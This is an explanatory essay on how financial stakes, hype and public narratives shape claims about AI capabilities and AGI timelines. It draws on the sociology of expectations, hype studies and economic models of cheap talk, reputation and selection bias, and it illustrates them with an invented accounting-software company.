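# How financial incentives and public narratives shape claims about AI capabilities and timelines

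## Who makes claims about AI, and what they stand to gain

Claims about artificial intelligence (AI) come largely from people with a stake in how their audience receives them. A company can raise money more cheaply if it persuades investors that its product will soon transform office work, and a critic can sell books by persuading readers that it won't. Economists, sociologists, psychologists, media scholars and lawyers have studied whether such interests change what people say about new technologies. They have also studied public narratives, which are the stories told in news, politics and advertising about where a technology is heading. Much of the debate is about hype, meaning promotion and attention that raise expectations of a technology, whether or not those expectations prove right.

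This research repeatedly addresses whether an interest shaped a claim and whether the claim was correct, two questions that writers on AI often confuse.

### Capability claims and timeline forecasts

A capability claim is a statement about what an AI system can do now. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, made one in September 2026 when he declared that "AGI has arrived" in response to GPT-6 Astra, a new model from OpenAI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most intellectual work, though definitions differ. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia processors, with 400,000 more to come, according to *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (Revell, 2026).

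A timeline forecast is a statement about when AI will reach a given level or have a given effect. In January 2026, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis put human-level AGI "five to 10 years" away (Fortune, 2026). Anyone with access to a model can test a claim about what it can do today, but nobody can check a forecast until its date arrives. An executive who exaggerates a model's current abilities may face a disappointed customer within weeks, but may have left the job by the time an exaggerated forecast proves wrong.

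### How much money depends on the answer

According to *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX (which includes the AI developer xAI) expect to spend up to $828 billion on data centres, chips and other capital investments in 2026. Not all of this money goes to AI, since SpaceX also builds rockets and Amazon builds warehouses. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) calculates that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier.

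Revenue has also grown quickly, from a much lower base. Analysts usually track it as a run rate, which is recent revenue extrapolated to a full year. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported a run rate of about $81 billion at the end of October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Parekh (2026), in *AI*, put OpenAI's at about $70 billion in November. The five big builders are therefore spending more than five times what the two best-known model developers take in, though the comparison is rough because the builders also earn AI revenue. Four of the five spent more cash in the third quarter than their operations brought in. Spending on that scale makes sense only if AI earns far more later than it does now, so a good part of the investment depends on beliefs about the future.

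### What each speaker gains

Company leaders have the most obvious stake. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its initial public offering on November 19, 2026, the largest in history according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Each of its seven founders now has a fortune of more than $20 billion, according to Cameron's *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (2026). Fore's *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee* (2026) notes that the founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Such a pledge weakens the motive of personal enrichment more than it weakens other motives. A founder who plans to give away a fortune may still want it to be large, and any chief executive wants customers, recruits and influence with governments.

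Employees should be counted among the interested parties, though they are often left out. Anthropic had around 5,300 employees in September 2026. Cameron valued their options and other equity at close to a quarter of a trillion dollars at the offer price, and Fore put the average employee's worth at over $40 million. When an engineer posts online about what an unreleased model can do, almost all of that engineer's savings may depend on the share price.

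Investors gain when later buyers have higher expectations of a company than they did. Sound Ventures, actor Ashton Kutcher's venture capital firm, put $435 million into Anthropic and now holds a stake worth around $7 billion. Suppliers gain through orders, a point TechSpot made about Nvidia in the headline *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. Banks earn fees from share sales. David Trainer, head of the investment research firm New Constructs, wrote before Anthropic's listing that Wall Street has a record of "choosing dollars over truth". Trainer also stands to gain, since a warning that other analysts failed to give is good publicity for a firm that sells research.

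Academics stand to gain grants, publications and attention. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (Thais, 2024) describes a "novelty trap" (Steve Rayner's term) in which funders offer plenty of money but expect results soon, so researchers benefit from exaggerating the speed and originality of their work and playing down doubts about safety and reliability. Thais adds that many leading academics take substantial funding from technology companies.

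Academics can also profit from low estimates of what AI can do. People who play down one technology are often promoting another. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, said in January 2026 that the field is "never going to get to human-level intelligence" by training large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude. At the time, he was launching a venture to build a rival kind of system that learns from video, which he called "the next AI revolution", as Fortune reported.

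Non-profits depend on donors. A group that works on the dangers of very powerful AI has a stronger case to put to them if such AI is near, while a group that works on present harms, such as biased hiring software, has a stronger case if talk of powerful AI is a distraction. Journalists depend on readers' attention. In the interview *How to Study the Phenomenon of Tech Hype* (Hendrix, 2026), political scientist Jascha Bareis said that a reporter who wants clicks on a story about the latest big statement from Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, helps hype circulate. Marché Arends, an investigative journalist in the same conversation, called many of her colleagues "stenographers".

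Professional forecasters probably have the best incentives to be accurate, because their reputations depend on their track records. Those incentives are strongest for questions that resolve soon, because someone who makes a striking forecast for 2040 can gain an audience now and face no penalty for many years if it is wrong.

Critics sell books, talks and expertise, and they have careers to build. In 2024, the scholars Hendrix interviewed began building a field called hype studies, which will matter more to universities and editors if hype grows. One of them, the sociologist Andreu Belsunces Gonçalves, said flatly that AI cannot deliver the profit promised from it. His stake in that view is no stronger evidence that he is wrong than Huang's shares are evidence that Huang is wrong.

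A speaker's incentives may also depend on the audience. A developer raising money gains from a high estimate of what its model can do, but may gain from a modest one when talking to a regulator.

### Five explanations for the link

Suppose an invented company, Ledgerwell, sells AI accounting software. In January 2027, while the company is raising money, its chief executive announces that the software will do all the work of a junior accountant within two years. She gains if investors believe her. Her announcement has at least five possible explanations, and more than one may be true.

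**Strategic exaggeration** means claiming more than one believes because one gains by it. On this account, the chief executive privately expects the job to take six years. Emails or internal plans that differ from her public statements would be evidence of this. Regulators call it AI washing when a firm overstates its AI to investors or customers. Thais gave an example from research in which the Chinese company Baidu cheated on ImageNet, an image recognition benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for scoring AI systems), to get exaggerated results for its marketing.

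**Motivated belief** is sincere. The chief executive expects success in two years, partly because so much depends on it. Her engineers bring her the demonstrations that work. She treats any failure as a fault the team will fix by spring, and takes each success as a sign of the company's future. She uses the same date in her private plans as in her speech, and she may be buying more shares, so an investigator would find no lie.

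**Selection effects** can skew public claims about AI even when money changes nobody's views. Suppose a hundred people knew accounting software well in 2024, and their honest AI timelines ranged from one year to never. The doubters didn't found companies, investors backed the boldest of those who did, and reporters called the founder with the shortest timeline. The public then hears "two years", although nobody changed their view for money. A sign of selection would be that the founder held her view before she had a stake in it. Selection can also affect critics, since people who expect little of AI are more likely to make a career of doubting it.

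**Choice of definition or measure** lets a speaker make a true claim that leaves an inflated impression of what an AI system can do. Ledgerwell may use "all the work of a junior accountant" to mean a set of 200 tidy bookkeeping exercises, while its listeners imagine that the accountant is no longer needed.

AGI is the clearest real example of a term whose meaning shifts. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and then welcomed reporters to "the AGI era". When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and was more of a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, concluded that it had become a marketing term. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, likewise found that its meaning had slipped since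 the time when only technical papers used it. Huang's declaration in September was his second of the year. TechSpot noted that for the first he had pointed to the popularity of AI agents, which is yet another standard. Hassabis's estimate of five to ten years may not contradict Huang's claim that AGI "has arrived", since the two may mean different things by the term.

Accurate financial figures can also differ depending on how they are calculated. Anthropic reported a run rate of $81 billion, revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026, and revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter, which would come to $68 billion over a year. All three figures are accurate, and Anthropic itself cautions that the run rate is neither standard accounting revenue nor a forecast. Reports of the company's market value differ too. AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026) gave $1.5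 trillion at the offer price of $83, while Cameron gave $1.27 trillion at the day's higher closing price of $97.17. The two figures must use different share counts, probably because one includes shares not yet issued under employees' options and similar awards.

Suspicious readers tend to forget that a claim can attract money because it is right. Ledgerwell's software may really be two years from doing the job, and investors may be funding the company because early customers told them they had watched the software improve. In that case, the company has a financial interest in the claim, but that interest hasn't distorted it.

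Fortune (2025) reported in March 2025 that many researchers regarded company leaders' talk of imminent AGI as marketing, and observed that such predictions help justify huge investments. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) calculates that the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic more than quadrupled during 2025, then rose from $30 billion to $105 billion by August 2026. Revenue does not establish whether AGI is near, and some customers buy because of what they have been promised. But part of Anthropic's revenue comes from usage charges, and dissatisfied customers can often cut their usage within weeks, so sales talk alone is a poor explanation for growth that has lasted this long.

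### An interested claim can be a true one

A claim deserves less weight as testimony when the speaker has an interest in it, but that does not make it evidence for the opposite. Suppose an outsider gives Ledgerwell's forecast a 30% chance before hearing the chief executive speak. If she would announce "two years" whether or not it was true, her announcement gives no information, and the chance stays at 30%. If she would certainly announce it when it was true, and would do so half the time when it was false, the chance rises to 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.5), or about 46%. The chance would fall below 30% only if she were more likely to make the claim when it was false than when it was true. That can happen, for instance if only companies in trouble make such announcements, but it needs its own evidence.

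Thais defined AI hype as claims about performance or capability that have no sound empirical or theoretical backing, but such claims can later turn out to be true. Low estimates can also be wrong. In 2024, Thais wrote that the flaws of language models left them "perhaps of limited practical utility". She hedged the point and was writing about the models of the time, but her estimate looks too low now that customers pay two developers at a rate of about $150 billion a year. She had no obvious financial stake in making it.

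To show that a promise fell short, one needs a claim with a date, a measure that both sides could have accepted beforehand, and an outcome. Many famous statements lack at least one of these. In a clip that Hendrix played in March 2026, Elon Musk said AI might be "smarter than any human by the end of this year" and would be so no later than the next. He set a deadline but no measure. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that AI of roughly this level "could come as early as 2026", which is consistent with almost any outcome. LeCun's "never" has no date, so it can't be confirmed, though a single success would refute it.

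Ledgerwell's forecast would be checkable if the company restated it to say that by January 15, 2029, the software will close the monthly accounts of fifty firms, and outside auditors will find no more errors than junior accountants make. If the software fails that test, the chief executive was wrong, but her stake in the company may not be the reason. Accountants and professors with nothing to gain might also have predicted two years if they had looked at the same software in 2027. Blaming her stake requires comparing her forecast with what such people predicted at the time, so researchers collect and score forecasts both from people who stand to gain and from people who don't.

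## How sociologists of science explain technological promises

Sociologists were studying promises about new technology long before the current AI boom, mostly in medicine, genetics and nanotechnology. Their field, the sociology of expectations, took shape in the 1990s within science and technology studies and examines how promises about the future affect the present. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, describe it as a move from looking into the future to looking at it. Sociologists in this field ask who says a technology will succeed, who believes them, and where money and effort go as a result, rather than whether the technology will succeed.

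### How a promise becomes a requirement

Harro van Lente, who wrote his doctoral thesis under Arie Rip in the early 1990s, developed the field's basic model, which he called the promise-requirement cycle. Supporters of a technology make a broad promise. If enough people find it believable, the supporters get money and what van Lente and Rip called a protected space, in which they face fewer challenges for a while.

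Funders, regulators and future users then turn the broad promise into specific demands that the people who made it must meet, such as a working prototype by a certain date. When the date arrives, the funders compare the results with the demands, and the supporters strengthen the promise, qualify it or drop it before the next round. Audétat (2022), in *Promising Technosciences in the Economy of Attention*, notes that the results can be far from the original promise, as long as they persuade someone to pay for another round.

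A company can meet its investors' milestone and then drop its original promise without anyone having tested it. Suppose the investors in Ledgerwell, the invented accounting company, hear that its software will do all the work of a junior accountant, and write a milestone of thirty paying customers by December into the deal. The company signs up thirty firms, which use the software mainly to sort receipts. It has met the milestone without anyone lying, and its next pitch is for an "assistant for accountants".

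Brown and Michael studied xenotransplantation, the use of animal organs and tissues in human patients, by interviewing researchers, surgeons, regulators and patients' representatives. In the early 1990s, researchers hoped that pig tissue carrying some human genetic markers would escape rejection by the patient's immune system, and one British company expected to be running clinical trials in 1996. A regulator recalled that whole-organ transplants had seemed "just round the corner". The official committee therefore included a transplant surgeon but no neurologist, although animal cells might also have had uses in the brain. The promise had influenced who sat on the committee before anyone knew whether the transplants would work. Researchers had expected few further problems once they overcame the fastest form of rejection, but they then found other immune barriers.

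Other cases don't follow van Lente's model. Audétat points to promises that produced results but lost their funding after a round or two because investors weren't interested. Other technologies kept their funding despite failing to deliver their breakthroughs. He thinks popularity explains part of the difference, since funders find a promise more compelling when the public is excited about it. That is plausible, but the explanation is circular unless researchers measure popularity before the funding decision and by something other than money.

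Some comparative evidence suggests that competition for money encourages bold promises. Audétat describes a study by Ulrike Felt of how the press in four countries covered high-temperature superconductors between 1987 and 1989. These materials carry electricity without resistance at less extreme cold than earlier superconductors. In the United States, where universities felt they needed public support to keep their public funding, newspapers ran stories of technological dreams and a race with Japan. In Switzerland, Germany and Austria, scientists saw no need to inform a wider public, and the press speculated far less about applications, even though an important discovery had come from an IBM laboratory in Zurich. The physics can't explain the difference because it was the same everywhere. But with only four countries to compare, different habits in journalism might explain it just as well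 as different funding.

### Promises that help to make themselves true

A statement is performative if it helps bring about or prevent what it describes. In sociologist Robert Merton's classic example, a rumour that a bank will collapse leads depositors to withdraw their money, which causes the collapse.

*On the economics of techno-scientific promises* (Joly, 2010) explains how promises can help a technology improve. Its promoters name a problem and present their technology as the solution. They need legitimacy, meaning a reason for society to commit itself, and they usually appeal to progress or urgency, for example by warning that others will take the market if Europe doesn't hurry. They also need credibility, which depends above all on support from specialists. If they get both, money and people move towards the technology, and it starts to improve through use. Complementary products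 appear, costs fall with scale, users learn, and each new user may make the technology more valuable to the others.

Approaches that get no early support fall behind and may never recover. Joly's example is agricultural research, where he thinks the commitment to genetically modified crops shut out farming methods based on ecology. Nobody can then be sure that the chosen approach was better, because the other never got the funding needed to test how well it could work.

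It is harder to judge whether a claim made by someone with a stake in AI was correct when belief in the claim helps make it true. Investors who believe in powerful AI help pay for the data centres on which developers train larger models. If those models then do what their promoters forecast, the forecast was accurate, but partly because investors believed it. A disinterested observer who gave a later date might have been reasoning well about a world in which investors stayed cautious.

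Pessimistic claims can be self-fulfilling too. One of Brown and Michael's interviewees, a biotechnology researcher, predicted that stem cell research would run into the same trouble as pig organ transplants. Brown and Michael point out that such a statement helps to hold the new field back, whether or not it is correct. A critic who persuades investors that AI is a dead end could likewise help to stall the field by reducing its funding.

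The economic sociologist Jens Beckert explains why people act on promises they can't check. In his 2016 book *Imagined Futures*, he argues that when nobody can calculate the odds, investors and managers rely on "fictional expectations", pictures of the future that they treat as if they were true and that may turn out to be accurate. Carrigan (2019), in *The consequences of our expectations*, lists four effects that Beckert attributes to these expectations: they give people a common focus, affect what happens by influencing what people do, encourage innovation because existing reality doesn't limit them, and motivate decisions about who gets resources. Beckert (2021) has since applied the idea to organisations, proposing to study them through the futures their members imagine.

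Belief alone cannot make a technology work. Enthusiasm for xenotransplantation attracted a lot of research funding in the 1990s, but it did not remove the immune barriers. The disappointment that followed did not end the field either. The researcher who was so pessimistic about stem cells thought that pig organs might one day return in a "phase two" with new people and better techniques, and in 2024 surgeons in Boston transplanted a gene-edited pig kidney into a living patient. Someone judging the promise in 2003 would have called it a failure, but today they would have to say it was far too early.

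### Why the people nearest a technology may be less certain

Brown and Michael also look at who believes a promise. They draw on Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist known for his work on nuclear missile guidance, who found that uncertainty about a technology depends on a person's distance from the work. The people who produce the knowledge are uncertain because they have seen how experiments go wrong. Outsiders who oppose the technology or back a competitor are uncertain as well. People in between, who use the knowledge without producing it, have the fewest doubts. On a graph of uncertainty against distance, the line dips in the middle, so MacKenzie called the dip the certainty trough.

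Some of the interviews fit this pattern. The gloomy biotechnology researcher worked at the Roslin Institute in Edinburgh, known for its work on cloning, and had seen several fields disappoint. He said people were chasing money and that "the pressure is to hype". A kidney surgeon further from stem cell research expected it to meet fewer obstacles than pig kidney transplants, which went "against basic biology" in a way that growing human cells did not. Brown and Michael call their evidence a small snapshot, and a few interviews can't establish a general pattern.

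Some sociologists of science also report that scientists often sound very certain when they are raising money, which is an awkward exception to their theory. They explain it by saying that the same person has two roles. As a researcher she knows the difficulties, and as an entrepreneur she uses her results to attract investment. This is realistic, but it makes the theory hard to refute, since any cautious scientist can count as a researcher and any confident one as an entrepreneur. A fair test would fix the roles beforehand, for example by comparing what the same people write in pitches to investors and in private technical plans.

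The roles of technical insider and investor are especially hard to separate at AI companies, because the engineers who see failed training runs often own large stakes in the company.

People can also be less certain about AI progress without expecting it to be slower. An engineer might think AGI could arrive at any time between 2027 and 2045, while an investor feels sure of 2035. The engineer is less certain but may well expect AGI sooner. The certainty trough therefore gives no reason to assume that people inside AI companies privately expect slower progress than they announce.

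### Gartner's curve and the business of rating promises

The best-known account of technological promises is the hype cycle, a curve of expectations over time that Gartner, a large information technology consultancy, began publishing in the 1990s. Expectations rise to a peak, fall into a "trough of disillusionment" and then recover more slowly as people learn what the technology is good for. Gartner places emerging technologies along the curve, and its clients use the charts to help decide when to invest.

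Many scholars reject the curve as a general law. Rip called it "plainly wrong" as a description, but granted that it tells a plausible story. Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*, objected that the curve is too linear and ignores how technologies change in use. The product that people finally adopt may be quite different from the one that excited them at the peak, in which case the curve combines the histories of two different products.

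Brown and Michael find the general story of early optimism and later disappointment circular, and their point applies to Gartner's curve. Observers take high expectations as a sign that a technology is young, and then explain the high expectations by its youth. An analyst can also dismiss almost any counterexample to the curve by saying that the technology hasn't reached its trough yet. Joly objects to the curve on moral grounds, because if disappointment is a natural stage, nobody has to answer for the promises that led to it. In medicine, those promises may have raised the hopes of people with incurable diseases.

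Pollock and Williams, Edinburgh scholars who have studied firms like Gartner for many years, think such criticism misses part of the chart's importance. In their 2026 book *After Hype*, they argue that companies, governments and investors use these charts and rankings to make decisions, so even an inaccurate chart can affect which technologies succeed. They contrast the "hype in the wild" of the dotcom boom with today's "tamed" hype, which analysts sort and rank. When generative AI became popular, analyst firms soon divided it into subfields such as autonomous coding, each with its own adoption curve.

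One of their cases is Juvo, a start-up that offered a digital financial identity to people with little access to banks. Its first pitch failed to interest analysts. It then described its product as "financial identity as a service", which fit how analysts classify products, and later won their endorsement and a partnership with Mastercard. The new description may have helped, though the case can't show how Juvo would have done without it.

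Firms that rate technological promises therefore have a financial interest too. They make money when clients feel they need help with a confusing stream of new technologies, and a profession now coaches companies on how to impress these firms. Gartner's Jackie Fenn told Pollock and Williams that a colleague had forecast in a 1998 chart that the dotcom bubble would burst. This counts in the chart's favour, but a firm that publishes many charts will get some forecasts right, and judging its accuracy would require counting the misses too.

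### Seven tenets for studying hype

*After Hype* also sets out seven tenets for the young field of hype studies:

1. **Groups create hype.** Founders get the credit or the blame, but their stories spread through networks of investors, analysts, journalists and regulators.
2. **Some technologies attract more hype than others.** In the 1980s industrial robots dominated public discussion, while programmable logic controllers, the computers that run factory machinery, got little attention and arguably mattered more.
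3. **Hype differs from its neighbours.** All bubbles involve hype, for example, but hype can fade or settle down without a crash.
4. **Practitioners know about hype and manage it.** Advisers tell start-ups to avoid phrases such as "game changer" and "we have no competitors", because experienced analysts distrust them.
5. **Hype shapes events and adapts to them.** A bold promise may help to create a research field, but founders later rewrite their stories as evidence arrives and audiences change.
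6. **Hype continues after the early stages.** A Nobel Prize for graphene research in 2010 brought that field new money and new promises years after the first excitement.
7. **Promise-makers increasingly have to answer for their claims.** Pollock and Williams see rankings, ratings and similar assessments as a growing check on what companies say.

Several of these tenets are advice about how to look at hype, so no observation would refute them. The tenet about accountability is a factual claim about change over time, and it could be wrong. One could test it by comparing companies that missed their own targets in 1999 with those that did so in 2025, and counting how many in each group lost funding or customers. Joly would probably expect little improvement, since he thinks Gartner's curve excuses broken promises. A high ranking also shows that a company has persuaded analysts, which isn't quite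 the same as keeping its promises to customers.

### The argument that AGI is "deep hype"

In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) applies this tradition to AI. He argues that ordinary hype is short-lived because it surrounds a particular product or breakthrough and soon meets disappointment, while deep hype can last for decades because it promises to transform civilisation at no fixed date. He supports this with statements and documents from prominent people in the field.

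He begins by noting that AGI has no agreed definition. Researchers disagree about what "general" means and whether current methods could produce AGI. He cites some who think language models can't achieve it and others who argued in 2023 that these models already had. This part of his case is strong, given how loosely company leaders use the term.

Next he argues that nobody can check the promise yet, because it involves nine kinds of uncertainty. Four concern AGI itself: what it is, what people will use it for, when it will arrive and what it will be worth. The other five concern its effects on government, the economy, relations between states, human survival and ethics.

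The claim about timing is weaker than the one about definitions. Belsunces Gonçalves describes an "ever-receding technological horizon", but the dates he quotes hardly recede. In 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave AGI a 50% chance by 2028. In June 2025 Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, said it would begin to happen in 2030. The date therefore moved by about two years in 14, whereas a date that stayed 17 years away would have moved to 2042. The comparison is rough because the two men made different kinds of statement.

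He uses the term "sociotechnical fictions" for imagined technologies that people present with the authority of science, in blog posts, prototypes and technical papers. These fictions are easier to produce than facts, and they make something that doesn't exist yet seem close enough to fund or regulate. Venture capitalists have an incentive to favor them because they back young companies in the hope of a few enormous successes, and he says these investors encourage founders to overpromise. Their money makes the promise look more solid, which attracts more attention and money.

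He adds that changes in announced timelines often reflect funding cycles. That would be direct evidence that interests shape forecasts, but he doesn't compare the dates of the forecasts with those of the funding rounds. Someone could make that comparison and also check whether forecasters with nothing to sell changed their estimates at the same time.

He concludes that deep hype makes AGI look inevitable, weakens democratic oversight and serves a political programme hostile to regulation. He counts warnings of catastrophe as deep hype because they also make the technology look powerful, an idea that other critics call criti-hype. His evidence is weakest for these political claims. He groups Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, with the "cyberlibertarians" who distrust government control of technology, yet he also cites Yudkowsky's 2023 article in *Time*, which called for shutting AI development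 down. Some of the people he groups together therefore want opposite things from governments.

### Does calling AGI a fiction assume that it won't happen?

In one passage, Belsunces Gonçalves's argument depends on AGI being impossible. He writes that AGI functions as a fiction "precisely because it is not technically feasible", although elsewhere he says only that its feasibility is in dispute. If the argument needs AGI to be impossible, it assumes what AGI's supporters deny, and a study of what company leaders say can't establish that AGI is impossible.

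He could fall back on a weaker definition, closer to Beckert's, that treats as fiction any picture of an unknown future that people act on. Much of his argument would still hold, including the loop between stories and investment. But aeroplanes were also fictions in this sense in 1900, so calling AGI a fiction would no longer count against it. A confident forecast that AGI will never arrive would be a fiction too. His definition of deep hype also includes "overpromising", and nobody can know that a promise is excessive without some view of what is achievable.

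The open date has become less of a shield since he wrote, because Huang and others now say that AGI is already here.

### Explaining true and false beliefs in the same way

A wider objection to the sociology of expectations is that it offers no way to tell which promises will come true. Brown and Michael record one person who thinks stem cells will repeat the failures of pig organ transplants and another who thinks they won't. The researchers explain how each statement serves the speaker's side, but don't judge who has the better case.

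Sociologists of science draw on a principle of symmetry that the philosopher David Bloor set out in 1976. It holds that scholars should explain true and false beliefs by the same kinds of cause. Without it, they tend to say that people believed the winning theory because of the evidence and the losing one because of money or vanity. Pollock and Williams want the study of hype to follow this principle and trace a claim's effects without deciding beforehand whether it is deceptive. They add that investors and managers have to decide before the evidence is available, so an explanation that depends on knowing the outcome can't describe their situation.

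Symmetry is a good rule for explaining why people believed something. If Ledgerwell raised money in 2027 because of a good demonstration and a persuasive founder, those remain the causes whether or not the software works in 2029.

The symmetry principle lets scholars count evidence among the causes of a belief. A symmetrical study of AI would examine how far working demonstrations, money and storytelling each persuaded investors. Accounts that mention only money and storytelling break the principle in the critics' favour, and some work on AI hype comes close to doing this.

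Another objection is that the approach rarely makes predictions that could be proved wrong. Pollock and Williams partly accept this. They say earlier work often assumed that promises would come true because people believed them, and had trouble following what happened when results fell short. They want studies that track promises for longer, though few research grants last more than two or three years.

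Some of the field's ideas lead to predictions. Joly observes that promoters call a technology revolutionary when they address investors, but nothing unusual when they address a worried public. Anyone could check this for AI by comparing what a company tells investors and regulators in the same month. If many companies described their technology the same way to both, Joly's pattern would not hold for AI. Performativity is harder to test, because the test requires comparing technologies that were equally promising at the start and differed only in how much people promoted them.

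Some scholars in the field doubt that they can leave it to others to judge whether claims are true. In *Will the bubble burst?*, Michalec (2025), a member of the hype studies group, asks who has the authority to separate true claims from false ones, and whether her colleagues have the means to speak up when a claim is nonsense. She also admits that researchers use buzzwords to sell their own work. She argues that much hype calls for reflection but that some occasions call for fact-checking, and she singles out the regulation of safety-critical equipment and the use of public money as areas that need precise definitions.

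## Economic models and experiments on interested forecasters

Sociologists of expectations study how a promise moves through laboratories, funding bodies and markets, while economists usually model an interaction between two people. One has information that the other needs to make a decision, and the informed person gains if the other believes a particular answer.

### Cheap talk

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it and the listener can't check it. A chief executive's prediction that AGI will arrive in three years is close to cheap talk. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced the standard model of cheap talk. In the model, once each side has adapted to the other, the speaker reveals only the range in which the truth lies.

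Suppose the head of Ledgerwell, the fictional accounting company, knows what share of a junior accountant's tasks her software can do. Investors think any figure from 0% to 100% is equally likely. They want to guess correctly, and she wants their guess to be 10 points too high. If they took her figures at face value, she would say 60% when the truth was 50%. They would learn to subtract 10 points, and she would start saying 70%. Because she would exaggerate more each time they adjusted, investors could not rely on any precise figure she gave.

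Vague claims can still be credible. Suppose the forecaster says only "low" when the true figure is under 30% and "high" when it is over. Investors who hear "low" guess 15%, the middle of that range, and those who hear "high" guess 65%. If the truth is exactly 30%, she would like them to believe 40%, and both guesses are 25 points away from that. She does better by saying "low" when the figure is below 30% and "high" when it is above, so it is in her interest to tell the truth.

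If she wanted investors to overestimate by only 2 points, her statements could credibly distinguish five ranges, the lowest running from 0% to 4% and the highest from 64% to 100%. A speaker who wants a high estimate can therefore be believed in more detail about bad news than about good news. If she wanted them to overestimate by 25 points or more, she could not credibly distinguish even two ranges, and investors would learn nothing from her.

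Investors might also ignore her from the start. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, notes that every cheap talk game has a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the messages carry no information. This is the only possible outcome when the speaker wants the same response whatever the truth is. A company that wants investment whether or not its product works is close to that case. Most companies probably don't fit it exactly, since few founders want to spend years on something they know will fail.

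*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models of verifiable disclosure, in which speakers can withhold information but can't lie. Capability claims become more like verifiable disclosure once outsiders can test an AI model, while timeline forecasts stay closer to cheap talk. When speakers can't lie, listeners should pay attention to what they leave out. If a developer publishes scores on nine of ten well-known benchmarks, the tenth score was probably poor. Statements that disadvantage the speaker can also carry more information than cheap talk, and some people argue that AI companies' warnings of danger are an example.

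### How much an interested forecast should count

Suppose a listener thinks AGI has a 30% chance of arriving soon, and everyone agrees on what "AGI" and "soon" mean. An interested speaker says "soon" 95% of the time if AGI is coming soon and 80% of the time if it isn't. When she says it, the listener's estimate should rise to (0.30 × 0.95) / (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.80), or about 34%. A disinterested speaker, who says "soon" 80% of the time if it is true and 20% if it is false, would raise the estimate to about 63%.

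The interested speaker's statement is much stronger evidence when it goes against her interest. If she says "not soon", the listener's estimate should fall to about 10%, just as it would if the disinterested speaker said it, because each of them is four times as likely to say "not soon" when it is true as when it is false. A critic who makes a living by doubting AI has the opposite incentive, so listeners should take notice when that critic says AGI is close.

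It would take about eight interested speakers who reached the same view independently to move the listener as far as one disinterested speaker. Executives who read the same papers and hire each other's staff don't judge independently, so in practice it would take more.

Listeners who don't know about the speaker's interest do badly. A listener who mistakes the interested speaker for a disinterested one raises his estimate to 63% when she says "soon", which she does about 85% of the time. Averaged over everything she might say, his estimate is 55%, although the true chance is 30%. Ottaviani and Squintani (2015) added listeners like him to Crawford and Sobel's model by allowing the receiver to believe that the sender always tells the truth, and found that this drastically changes the outcome.

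The percentages here are invented. To apply the method to a real chief executive, a listener would need to know how often that person says "soon" when it is false, and nobody has that figure.

### How reputation distorts forecasts

Wanting to be hired again gives a forecaster a reason to be accurate, but economists who model reputations have found that it can also distort her forecasts. Suppose the usual estimate for AGI is 2040 and a forecaster's own evidence points to 2030. Weighing both, she expects 2035. If clients judge her mainly by whether she seems well informed, she may publish 2038, because an unusual forecast looks like a mistake until the outcome is known. If she is competing with many others for a single prize, she may publish 2031, because she would gain little by being right along with everyone else.

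A forecaster may publish a forecast that differs from her real opinion even if she owns no shares in an AI company. A cluster of similar forecasts may therefore be weaker evidence than it looks, and a bold forecast may be more extreme than what its author believes.

Reputation can also help a biased speaker. If a company reports small, checkable results accurately for years, people will trust it more when it makes one large claim they can't check.

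### Selection without lying

A group's forecasts can be skewed even if every member is honest. Suppose people's estimates of when AGI will arrive follow a normal distribution around 2045, with a standard deviation of 10 years. If only those whose estimate is earlier than 2040 join the field, about 31% of people join, and their average estimate is about 2034. The average among everyone else is about 2050. Reporters who interview only people in the field would get an average estimate about 11 years earlier than the population's.

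The size of this effect depends on how strict the selection is. If people with estimates before 2040 were only twice as likely to join as others, the field's average would be about 2042, less than three years early.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies when powerful AI might arrive, argues in *Selection bias from optimistic experts* that something like this has biased AI forecasts by decades. It starts from the premise that a person's forecast depends partly on knowledge of AI and partly on other things, such as general optimism, which seems hard to dispute. The next premise is that optimists are more likely to go into AI research, and more likely still to work on AGI. This is also plausible, though some people go into the field because they are frightened, and others because it pays well.

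AI Impacts then assumes that forecasts rest largely on personal judgement, because a fixed, checkable procedure would leave less room for a forecaster's temperament. Finally, it observes that the selected groups do most of the public forecasting. Of the surveys it had recorded, 80% were aimed at AI or AGI researchers, and such researchers made 29 of the 41 individual statements since 2000 in a collection of past predictions. If all this holds, published forecasts will tend to be too early.

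In that collection, AGI researchers' median date was about two decades earlier than that of other AI researchers. AI Impacts thinks gaps like this are probably an upper limit on the bias, and that most of the bias is in the smaller, selected group. Similarly, in the invented example above, the people who joined the field are 11 years from the overall average, while those who stayed out are five years from it, because more people stayed out than joined.

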